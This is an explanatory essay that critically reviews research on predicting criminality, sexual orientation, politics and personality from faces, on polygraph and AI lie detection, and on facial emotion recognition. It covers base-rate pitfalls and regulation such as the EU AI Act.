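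Bowyer and colleagues showed that a program can appear to recognise criminals by detecting differences between the sources of its photographs. They were responding in part to a 2020 study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97 percent accuracy. That study represented criminals with 5,000 mugshots from one American collection, all scanned from prints with the same model of camera. It represented non-criminals with 5,000 photographs of live people from five other collections, stored in a different file format. Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple program on 1,721 mugshots from the same American collection and 1,721 pictures of faces from an unrelated one, and it separated new examples with 95.86 percent accuracy. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected few or no convicted criminals, and it classed 63 percent of them as criminals. The program had learned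 to recognise collections of photographs. During the review of Bowyer and colleagues' paper, one of the two researchers behind the 2020 study told them that the pair had agreed to retract it.

This fault has a technical remedy. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any such study in which the images for each label come from a different source. They suggest using better images, such as those of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They mention a Cornell University study that took both kinds of face from a single source, in which human judges did slightly better than chance. Its author thought that context outside the face probably explained many of their decisions and warned against using the results in criminal justice.

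Bowyer and colleagues expect that even a perfect design would fail because of the category "criminal". They imagine five photographs of one man: before he thinks of committing a crime, after he has decided to, after he has done it, in prison, and after his release. A developer has to label each photograph. Labeling all five criminal assumes that people are born criminals. Labeling only some of them criminal assumes that having the idea, committing the act or receiving the sentence changes the man's face. They add that laws vary, so a marijuana user may be a criminal under American federal law but not under state law.

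A program could be trained to predict convictions, which are a matter of record, instead of character. It might do a little better than chance for reasons Goring would have recognised, since prisoners are poorer than average and poverty can affect how people look. It might also learn whom police and juries distrust on sight, and anyone who used its predictions to judge character would then be treating that prejudice as evidence.

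### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

Sexual orientation is a harder case for critics than criminality. People do differ in whom they are attracted to, and users of dating sites state it themselves, so both the category and the label are far better. The dispute is mostly about what signal the photos contain.

Stark's main example is Wang and Kosinski's 2018 study, which guessed sexual orientation from faces. They used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating site, all of white users. VGG-Face, a network built to recognise individuals, turned each face into a long list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers went with being gay or straight. They tested it on pairs of people, one gay and one straight, so random guessing would be right half the time. With one photograph of each person, the program picked correctly for 81 percent of the pairs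 of men and 71 percent of the pairs of women. With five photographs, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. Human judges scored 61 and 54 percent.

These scores are for choosing within a pair. In a crowd, the program would be right much less often about the men it picked out as gay. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men the program ranked as most likely to be gay, 53 would be straight.

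Wang and Kosinski also thought they knew why the program worked. Gay men's faces tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men's, while lesbians' faces tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women's. This fitted the theory that exposure to hormones in the womb influences sexual orientation. A second program, which used only the outlines and positions of facial features, still scored 85 percent for men and 70 percent for women when given five photographs of each person.

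In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell noted that in the same average faces, the straight woman wore eyeshadow and the lesbian did not, and the gay man wore glasses. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell were machine-learning researchers at Google, and Todorov was a psychologist who studied first impressions. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions and found these differences in the answers. Among men under 31, straight men were also 75 percent more likely than gay men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and 39 percent more likely to work outdoors. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that hormones might explain both straight men's heavier facial hair and their darker skin in the photographs.

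The critics then tried to guess orientation without photographs. A rule that used only women's answers about eyeshadow could tell a lesbian from a straight woman 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as make-up, hair length and glasses, raised this to 70 percent, one point below the neural network's score with a single photograph. A rule that used only height, which people can't change, was right 51 percent of the time.

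They suggested that camera angle explained the differences in face shape. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and one taken from above does the reverse. The nostrils were more visible in the average faces of straight men and lesbians, which suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high. VGG-Face is supposed to ignore such differences, but a researcher in New Zealand had shown that its output reveals both whether a person is smiling and which way the head is facing.

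The survey shows that grooming carries enough information to explain the program's result for women with one photograph, but not that the program used that information. The critics gave no comparable score for men, for whom the program did better. Their explanation was simpler than the hormonal one, but it still needed testing.

### What the controls left

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested it on 20,910 new dating-site photographs of people from many countries. Before training, Leuner discarded pictures in which the head tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees or turned sideways by more than 15. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each program got right with one photograph per person.

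| What the program had to work with | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The whole face | 68 | 77 |
| Only the positions of facial features | 62 | 72 |
| The face blurred to 25 coloured squares | 63 | 72 |
| The whole face, with beards equally common in both groups | 67 | not tested |
| The whole face, with glasses equally common in both groups | 67 | not tested |

Balancing the beards and the glasses made almost no difference, so neither habit alone explains the result for men. The evidence for the critics' camera-angle explanation was only slightly stronger. Straight women did hold the camera higher, but the correlation between angle and orientation was only 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. However, Leuner had already discarded the photos with steeper angles, which made a strong correlation harder to find. Leuner also ran the programs on pairs of portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues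 had posed for with different angles, glasses, beards and make-up. Every program gave both pictures of a person the same label, but the portraits showed only three people.

The third row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that the program reads faces. Twenty-five coloured squares, which show no jaw, nose or forehead, worked as well as the positions of the features. Something about colour and light differed between the groups, perhaps partly because the photographs came from different websites. All the straight people's photographs came from one general site, while over 90 percent of those that Leuner first downloaded of gay men and of lesbians came from two sites that served only them. This is close to the flaw that Bowyer and colleagues found in the research on criminality.

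In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) masked more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. A program could still classify people's sexual orientation well above chance. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures, and the average brightness of red, green and blue was enough on its own to classify orientation better than chance.

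Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. In each, a program again guessed orientation from photographs better than chance, but the studies also weaken the original explanation for that result. Wang and Kosinski answered the objection that dating photographs are unusual by saying that their program did about as well on Facebook profile pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that people choose their Facebook pictures too. In one earlier study, human judges identified gay men in 58 percent of cases from pictures the men had posted themselves, and in 52 percent when friends had posted the pictures.

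A program can guess sexual orientation from self-posted photographs better than chance. It remains unproven that it does so by detecting an inner nature in the structure of the face, and much of the signal evidently comes from elsewhere. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) make the related criticism that studies of this kind pursue scientific precision by removing the context from something inherently social.

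### The privacy defence

Kosinski and Wang say that the second claim was never their point. They say they used widely available software and public photographs rather than building a tool, were alarmed to find that the combination exposed people's sexual orientation, and decided that the public should know. In countries that punish homosexuality with death, an official who wanted to find gay men would not care whether the program used jaw shape or glasses to identify them.

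This is a strong reply, and later research strengthens it. Dawei Wang concludes that people cannot protect themselves by masking or blurring their pictures, since a strip of background is enough, so the burden should fall on companies and governments. Kosinski and Wang are more pessimistic about privacy law, because hackers and foreign agencies will ignore it. They argue that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on human rights and tolerant societies. Both remedies are non-technical.

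Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern is real but attribute it mainly to mass surveillance, which the East German secret police conducted with paper files. They object to the impression that a machine has found something in people's faces that nobody can hide. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, think that such research does harm when people believe it. They describe a process of laundering, in which a machine-learning study makes a discredited idea look like a technical finding. On this view, the warning can help create the danger, because a police force that reads that the method works may buy a product that hardly does and arrest people based on its results.

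The defence would be more convincing if Kosinski and Wang had kept to it. A warning about privacy requires only the first claim, but they also write that the match between their results and the hormone theory supports the validity of the classifier, which again links faces to an inner nature. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Kosinski later predicted that programs would soon measure intelligence, political orientation and criminal inclinations from faces alone.

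### Politics, personality and pay

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski used a program to predict political orientation from pictures of more than a million people on Facebook and a dating site. Given a liberal and a conservative, the program correctly told them apart 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for human judges. Some of its accuracy came from demographics, because older people, men and white people are more often conservative. When the two people were alike in age, gender and ethnicity, its accuracy was 69 percent.

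A follow-up by Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) applied the strictest controls of any study described here. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions, the same head position, hair pulled back and no make-up or jewellery. After they adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the program's guesses still correlated at 0.22 with people's scores on a political questionnaire. Human judges did about as well, at 0.21. The program's guesses accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in people's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the program would put two random people in the right order about 57 percent of the time.

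That remainder is small, but it is evidence against the view that such programs detect only grooming and camera angles. It does not show that political views are inborn. Kosinski and Wang list three ways a face and a trait can become connected: the trait can shape the face, as habits do over the years; the face can shape the trait, because people treat one another according to looks; or something else can shape both. A correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these. Whatever the cause, a guess that is right 57% of the time is a poor basis for any decision about a particular person.

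The newest research of this kind is about work rather than politics. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used a program to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates on the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted the rank of the business school people had attended, their pay, their seniority and how their careers progressed. According to the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, the scores predict about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background.

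The construct here is personality, and the program's scores are only weakly related to it. Its developers trained it in 2020 on volunteers' photographs and their answers to a questionnaire about themselves. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with those answers, only slightly higher than the laboratory result for politics. Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* notes that the 2020 paper is among about two dozen that critics have cited as "ML-laundered", the term Andrews and colleagues use.

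The success in predicting pay does not repair this link, because a face can affect a salary without revealing anything about character. If employers prefer people who look confident, a program that scores confident looks will predict who earns more, even if those people are no more confident than anyone else. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* reports that the researchers' possible mechanisms include how others perceive a person and how people present themselves in photographs, as well as genes and hormones. An employer who hired by the score might therefore automate the preferences of earlier employers while believing that the score measured conscientiousness.

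The team has described the measure's practical prospects in different ways. *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, an abstract, notes that any employer can obtain the measure, that applicants cannot manipulate it as easily as a questionnaire, and that firms could widely adopt it for hiring and promotion. Niessner (2025), one of the four authors, says in slides from February that they do not advocate using the measure to screen job applicants, and calls reading personality from faces a form of statistical discrimination. The slides also recall HireVue, which claimed in 2019 that its video-interview software could assess personality traits and overall aptitude for a job, and which met considerable opposition. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. *Study Suggests AI Can Infer Career Trajectory From a Single Photo* observes that the new findings come as employers are using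 AI more in recruitment and promotion.

### The European ban and its gaps

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kosinski thinks such programs are dangerous because they work, while critics worry that people will wrongly believe in them. Regulators do not have to settle this dispute, because the ban applies whether or not the inference is correct.

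The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. Nor does it cover the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement, although Kosinski and Wang had most reason to fear use by the police. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a European university could repeat the 2018 study.

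The ban has another gap because it applies to "biometric" data, which means data about a person's body or behaviour. Dawei Wang's program needed only the background of a picture, and in 2013 Kosinski predicted intimate traits from the pages people "liked" on Facebook. A company could argue that the ban covers neither method because it was written for faces and bodies, though European data protection law still restricts such inferences.

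The list of forbidden inferences also leaves out honesty, intelligence and personality. Another clause of the same article prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of their personality, which would probably rule out a program like Wu and Zhang's if anyone sold it for that purpose. The Act allows recruitment software but classes it as high-risk, so its makers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. If a system meets those requirements, a European employer may use it to guess from an applicant's face how conscientious she is, though not how she votes. The American state laws that Niessner lists are weaker. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants about AI analysis of video interviews and get their consent, and Maryland requires consent to face recognition in interviews.

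## Detecting lies from bodily signs

For about a century, people have tried to judge honesty by measuring the body with instruments. Lie detection has a firmer basis than the search for the born criminal, because people do lie, and sometimes anyone can check whether they did. But a lie detector works only if lying produces a bodily response that an instrument can record and that honest people seldom produce for other reasons, and this assumption is doubtful.

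### How an examiner scores a polygraph test

The polygraph, which John Larson invented in 1921, records a person's pulse, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity while an examiner asks questions. Many things besides lying change these measurements, so examiners compare a person's responses to different questions instead of looking for a fixed level that marks a lie.

Suppose money is missing from an office. In the standard format, the comparison question test, the examiner asks a relevant question ("Did you take the money?") and a vaguer comparison question ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). Most people have something to hide about the second question, so the theory predicts that an innocent person will react more strongly to it, while the thief will react more strongly to the first. In one common scoring system, the examiner scores each pair of responses from −3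 to +3 and uses the total to classify the result as deceptive, not deceptive or inconclusive.

But an innocent suspect also knows which question matters. Someone who fears being disbelieved may react most strongly to the question about the money, just as the thief does. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the research arm of the US National Academies, gives two opposite predictions for what happens when the stakes rise. Guilty people may become easier to spot because they have more to lose, or honest people may become more frightened and fail more often. The review committee found too little data to decide between them. It did find some evidence that truthful people may respond as liars are supposed to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

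### What the 2003 review found

The committee took its accuracy figures from 57 studies, which covered 3,099 examinations in laboratories and 582 in real investigations. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers, often students or military trainees, commit a mock crime and then deny it. The committee summarised each study with an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing would give 0.5. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field.

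An index of 0.86 does not mean that 86 percent of verdicts are right, because the share of correct verdicts also depends on where the examiner sets the threshold and how many people are lying. Among studies whose threshold led to false accusations against about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, at least when subjects haven't been trained to beat the test. It thought even these accuracy rates were too high. Volunteers in mock-crime studies risk very little. Field studies often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and the examination itself may have prompted those confessions. Field examiners may also know the evidence before they start.

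The National Research Council criticized the theory more than the results. It found that almost a century of research gave little reason to expect very high accuracy, because fear and anxiety affect the measurements whether or not a person is lying. For the same reason, it expected more work on technique to bring "only modest improvements in accuracy". Attempted repairs fit this forecast, since newer studies found no higher accuracy than older ones and computer scoring had yet to fulfil its promise.

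The concealed information test is one repair that does address the theory. An examiner asks about details that only the culprit would know, such as which of five drawers held the money, and looks for a reaction that shows recognition of the true one. An innocent person who does not know the right drawer has no reason to fear it more than the other four. The median index for these tests was 0.88, against 0.85 for comparison question tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test requires a known event with secret details, which an employer screening its staff for possible spies does not have.

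### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening is harder than investigating a crime. With no incident to ask about, an examiner must ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever had unauthorised foreign contacts, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Spies are also rare. To show how much this matters, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a polygraph with an index of 0.90, which was higher than the committee thought the evidence justified.

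| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to look for eight spies among 1,606 people. At the strict threshold, eight of the ten spies would pass and keep their access to secrets. The strict test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

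The last row of the table is the positive predictive value, sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). At the sensitive threshold the detection rate s is 0.8, the false alarm rate f is 0.16 and the base rate b is 0.001. This gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5 percent.

The effect of better accuracy is easier to see if we divide the number of spies who fail by the number of loyal employees who fail:

(s / f) × (b / (1 − b)) = 5 × 1/999, or about 1 to 200.

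Engineers can improve only the first factor, s / f, because the second depends on how many spies there are. If they halved the false alarm rate without missing any more spies, the ratio would improve to about 1 to 100, and 99 percent of those who failed would still be loyal. For half of them to be spies, the false alarm rate would have to fall 200-fold, to 0.08 percent. In a mock-crime experiment where half the volunteers are guilty, about 83 percent of the people the original test flagged would be guilty. An agency that bought the test because of that figure would be badly misled, since far fewer than half of the people it screens are spies.

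Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who test positive, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. The committee therefore advised that if agencies kept using it for screening, they should investigate a failed test in detail and never act against an employee because of the result alone. It accepted that the polygraph might still deter spies or frighten people into admissions. Those benefits depend on people believing that the machine works, and the committee warned that officials who believe this too may neglect other precautions.

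### A ban with an exemption for government

American law had restricted the polygraph long before the review. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, in force since December 1988, generally bars private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff, with certain exemptions, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Under the Act, workers also cannot sign these rights away in a contract. This remedy is non-technical, and the general ban applies even if the machines improve.

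The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government. It also lets the federal government test employees of defence contractors for counterintelligence purposes. In 2003, the great majority of American police departments used polygraph tests in hiring. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had a polygraph programme covering about 800 employees. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), Congress expanded it to 13,000 employees in 1999 and to about 20,000 the next year. Some laboratory staff objected, and in 2001 Congress asked the National Academies to examine the evidence. The resulting review, published by the National Academies Press in 2003, concluded that polygraph screening was too inaccurate to justify relying on it in federal agencies.

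Spies are presumably much rarer than dishonest cashiers, so the exemption permits screening where a failed test is weakest as evidence. One can defend the exemption by arguing that spies do far more damage. That justifies spending more on catching them, but it does not make the test better at finding them.

### iBorderCtrl

Later inventors replaced the polygraph's sensors but mostly kept its assumption. Some tried to detect stress in the voice. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million on a three-year trial of one such product and decided that it was not useful. The paper is mainly about iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded with 4.5 million euros from 2016. Its developers wanted to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU and to detect what they called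 "biomarkers of deceit".

Under the plan, a traveller would sit in front of a webcam before the journey and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would track 38 features, such as blinks, head movements and reddening of the face. A neural network would score each second of video from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive), and the system would average the scores for each answer. A human guard would then question suspicious travellers further.

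In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018), the developers accept that no single gesture reveals a lie. They believed they had avoided the weakness of older methods because their network learns combinations of gestures from examples, so it doesn't depend on a psychologist being right about any one gesture. But the network can find a useful combination only if liars share one that honest people lack. Leaving the theory out of the program does not remove that assumption, and only a test on new people can show whether it holds.

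O'Shea and colleagues tested the system on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with harmless items and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received false identities and a forbidden item, such as soap powder that stood for drugs. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one honest and one lying. It was right 75.55 percent of the time about the honest volunteers and 73.66 percent of the time about the liars. Accuracy varied widely between people. It was 100 percent for several, but 38 percent for one honest volunteer and 10 percent for one liar.

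Accuracy rose to about 96 percent when the training data included other moments from the same people's interviews. Each volunteer was in either the honest group or the lying group, so the network could have succeeded partly by recognising people, much as the programs in the last section recognised collections of photographs. O'Shea and colleagues gave a similar explanation and expected a larger and more varied sample to help with new faces. That is a sensible technical fix for a small sample, and this one had only three women among the honest volunteers. But adding more role-players would not show how a frightened asylum seeker behaves when their future depends on the answer.

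Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik dispute the assumptions that small facial movements reveal anxiety, that anxiety reveals lying, and that lying reveals guilt. Any of these can be wrong. An honest traveller may be anxious, and a traveller who lies about a family quarrel may have broken no law. They then grant the assumptions for the sake of argument and apply the reported error rates to 1,000 travellers, 50 of whom lie. The system would catch about 37 liars and flag about 232 honest people, so only 13.7 percent of those flagged would be liars (the positive predictive value). If one traveller in 1,000 lied, that figure would be 0.3 percent. About a quarter of all travellers would have to lie for half of those flagged to be liars.

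### The trial and the court case

The project tested its system with border guards from Hungary, Latvia and Greece. A reporter for The Intercept (2019) took the lie-detection test at the border and learned the result only by formally requesting personal data. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary on CORDIS, states that the work "validated the basic concept" but gives no accuracy figure for lie detection. In a list of questions and answers quoted by Techdirt (2023), the project admitted that the system would sometimes take honest people for liars, which might prejudice a border guard against them. The same document stated that there were no plans to introduce the system anywhere in the EU.

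Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked to see the evidence behind the project. The EU agency that managed the grant released a few documents but withheld many others to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer sued in 2019. According to *Breyer Case*, by the law firm De Bandt, the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal in December 2021 because the agency had not fully examined the request and had released too little. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* says the ruling gave access to general discussion of the technology's reliability, ethics and legality, but other information could still be withheld to protect commercial interests.

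Breyer appealed for the rest and lost in September 2023. The Court of Justice held that public funding alone does not entitle the public to see commercially sensitive documents. It also found that the lower court was wrong to rely on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, since having that duty does not prove they complied with it, but this mistake did not change the outcome. Neither court ruled on whether the lie detector worked. The lawsuit forced the agency to release many documents, some partly redacted, but outsiders still could not test the system.

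### Newer programs for faces and voices

Researchers have since tried much larger neural networks and combined video with sound. Communications of the ACM reports that a program by the computer scientist Julia Hirschberg and colleagues did best, at 73 percent, when it used both speech and facial features. Hirschberg thinks the combination helps because some people give themselves away in only one of the two.

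Programs do much worse on unfamiliar recordings. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to detect lies across different collections of video and audio. The best of 21 teams reached 62.4 percent, compared with about 54 percent for people in earlier research. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's competition, in which the winner reached 71.35 percent. That is progress, but the next two teams reached only about 57 percent, and their low scores on a second measure suggest that their programs put nearly every clip in the same class. The winning team converted facial movements into written descriptions and had a language model look for signs of mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed feelings. The method is new but still treats these states as evidence of lying.

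The accuracy of the system in *DecepGPT* (2026) depended heavily on the test. It was 87.82 percent on a collection of courtroom videos, but averaged 60.11 percent when the developers trained the system on two other collections and tested it on a third. According to Zhu and colleagues, the courtroom collection's creators labelled its 121 clips by how the cases ended, for example in a guilty verdict or an exoneration. A truthful denial by someone wrongly convicted could therefore be labelled a lie.

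*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests language models on deception, adds that the signs of lying vary between individuals and cultures. More varied training data could help a program adapt to known differences, but it cannot help the program judge a stranger whose nervousness looks just like someone else's guilt.

### The case for words

Supporters of automated lie detection have a better argument for analysing what people say than for measuring bodily signs. Someone who invents a story has to supply details of events they didn't experience, and may avoid details that others could check. Psychologists have built interview methods on this idea. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports that hand-scored analysis of a statement's content reaches about 70 percent accuracy. Interviews designed to make lying mentally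 harder reach about 71 percent, compared with 56 percent for ordinary interviews. Unaided people, including professionals, often do no better than chance.

Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 programs that detect lies in written or transcribed statements. The programs' average accuracy was 74.4 percent, adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies. The researchers argue that such programs are the best method available because they match careful human scoring and can handle far more statements.

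Loconte and colleagues also found that accuracy had barely improved in 25 years, despite better software. Language models with additional training on examples of lies did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for an answer, did 1.2 points worse. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so these figures exclude the much stronger models released since. But a stronger model would not fix the main weakness they identify in the research, its data. Only about 12 percent of the research reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify. About a quarter used collections in which the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid writers, so a program could succeed by telling the two sources apart. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by almost five points on average,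 and in some earlier studies accuracy fell to chance when the kind of lie changed.

These faults are easier to repair than the polygraph's. Loconte and colleagues propose a large shared collection of statements in many languages and a general model trained on it, and better records of what really happened would give such a model more reliable training data. But even a better model could still flag more honest people than liars where lying is rare. If a program was right 74.4 percent of the time about both liars and honest people, and 5 percent of travellers lied, only about 13 percent of those it flagged would be liars, no better than iBorderCtrl. It would be more useful to a website sorting reviews already under suspicion, where perhaps half are fake and a mistake removes someone's review instead of keeping them out of a country. An investigator can also check a statement, unlike a blink.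 If a traveller names the hotel where they stayed, a guard can ring the hotel and clear them.

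## Recognising emotions from facial expressions

Software that recognises emotions starts from a sounder premise than lie detectors do. People get angry and afraid, their faces often move when they do, and friends read one another's faces with some success. But friends also know each other and what has just happened. Much emotion-recognition software works only from a stranger's face or voice, and employers have used it to judge their staff. The California Federation of Labor Unions says that MetLife and Humana monitored call-centre workers with a program that checked whether they sounded happy and receptive, and told supervisors which workers it had corrected most often. The federation's statement appears in *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that has since become law.

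### From six emotions to training data

Most of this software is built on basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s onwards. The theory holds that a few emotions each evolved with a facial expression that people everywhere share. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. An angry person, for example, should furrow their brows and tighten their lips. The theory allows that people sometimes hide or exaggerate a feeling out of politeness, but it treats the typical expression as a reliable sign of the emotion.

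Ekman tested this among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Fore villagers heard short stories and showed how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videos of nine villagers and chose one of six emotion words for each expression. They chose the intended word 73 percent of the time for happiness, 68 percent for sadness, 51 percent for anger and 46 percent for disgust, but did no better than chance for surprise and fear. The study showed that the two cultures share some ideas about what an emotional face looks like, but it did not record what the villagers' faces did when they were really angry or sad.

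The theory suits engineers because it gives them a short list of answers and a typical picture for each. Developers collect photographs or videos of faces, some posed by actors, and annotators give each one a label from the list. A neural network then learns to reproduce the labels. One network, which the psychologist Alan Cowen and colleagues used in a study described below, learned from 247,292 YouTube clips. The labels came from English speakers in India who watched the clips, rather than from the people who appeared in them, and the network predicts what proportion of such raters would apply each label to a new clip.

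A program trained in this way could be measuring how a face moves, what an observer would guess from the movement, or what the person feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that psychologists have often confused questions about how people produce expressions, how well others read the feeling behind them, and how others react to a face's appearance, whatever the feeling. Sellers of software can make the same mistake. A program that matches its annotators' labels for 90 percent of test photographs is good at predicting annotators' judgments. If the annotators believe that a scowl means anger, the program will label scowls as anger, and the test will count those labels as correct.

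Annotators' labels are valid when the user wants an observer's guess. For example, an actor rehearsing a speech may want to know how it comes across. But an employer who wants to know whether a worker is angry needs evidence linking the expression to the feeling.

### How often an angry person scowls

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether emotions can be read from faces. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published it. They set four conditions for reading an emotion from an expression. The expression is reliable if people usually make it when they have the emotion, and specific if they seldom make it otherwise. The pattern must also hold across situations and cultures. Finally, the inference must be valid, meaning that the person really has that emotion.

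The evidence on reliability was weak. The review's main figures come from an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which researchers provoked emotions and recorded people's faces. People made the predicted expression 19 percent of the time on average, with a range of 15 to 25 percent depending on the emotion. Angry people scowled more often than chance would predict, but at most about one time in four.

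Few of the studies reported how often people made the expression without having the emotion, so the review could not estimate specificity overall. But people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and they smile for reasons other than happiness. Psychologists have regarded a smile with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the corners of the eyes as a sign of real joy. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone.

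Suppose an employer's camera samples 1,000 moments of an office worker's day, and the worker is angry in 50 of them. Suppose also that the worker scowls in 20 percent of the angry moments and 5 percent of the others, mostly while reading something difficult. A program that detected scowls perfectly and flagged each one as anger would be right 10 times and wrong about 48 times, so only 17 percent of its warnings would be correct. It would also miss 40 of the 50 angry moments. A better camera or scowl detector could not improve these figures, because the program already makes no mistakes about scowls.

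On generality, the review found no study that had measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies. The available evidence was mixed. Ekman had photographed the Fore in daily life and assigned emotions to the pictures based on what he knew of each situation. When other researchers showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders' labels matched his no more often than chance. They also interpret the wide-eyed gasp, which Westerners associate with fear, as a threat.

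Validity is the hardest condition to test because no instrument records anger directly. Changes in heart rate and sweating do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so researchers compare faces with what people report feeling, or with what observers think they feel. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should use the word "agreement" where they usually use "accuracy". An error in an emotion label would be hard to find because researchers have no better measure to check it against.

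According to the review, facial movements carry a great deal of information, and measurements combined with enough context may one day reveal emotions. But it concludes that companies which try to read feelings from facial movements alone are asking the wrong question, however sophisticated their algorithms.

### Two readings of the same correlation

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) set off a dispute about how strong the link is with a newer analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, which combined studies of the same six emotions. Emotion and expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions, scored muscle by muscle, and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The average correlation between the strength of a reported emotion and the strength of the predicted expression was 0.30. They concluded that the emotions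 do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the combined effects reported in earlier reviews. They also objected that the main analyses excluded some studies, including those that followed the same person through several emotions, and they expected the association to be stronger with those studies included.

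Both sides can be right because they are judging the number for different purposes. For a psychologist studying whether expressions and emotions are connected at all, 0.30 is a substantial correlation. But differences in expression then account for about 9 percent of the differences in reported feeling. If both follow bell curves and we compare two people at random, the one with the stronger expression will have the stronger feeling about 60 percent of the time. A link this weak can still be enough for a theory of emotion, but a manager should not discipline anyone based on their expression.

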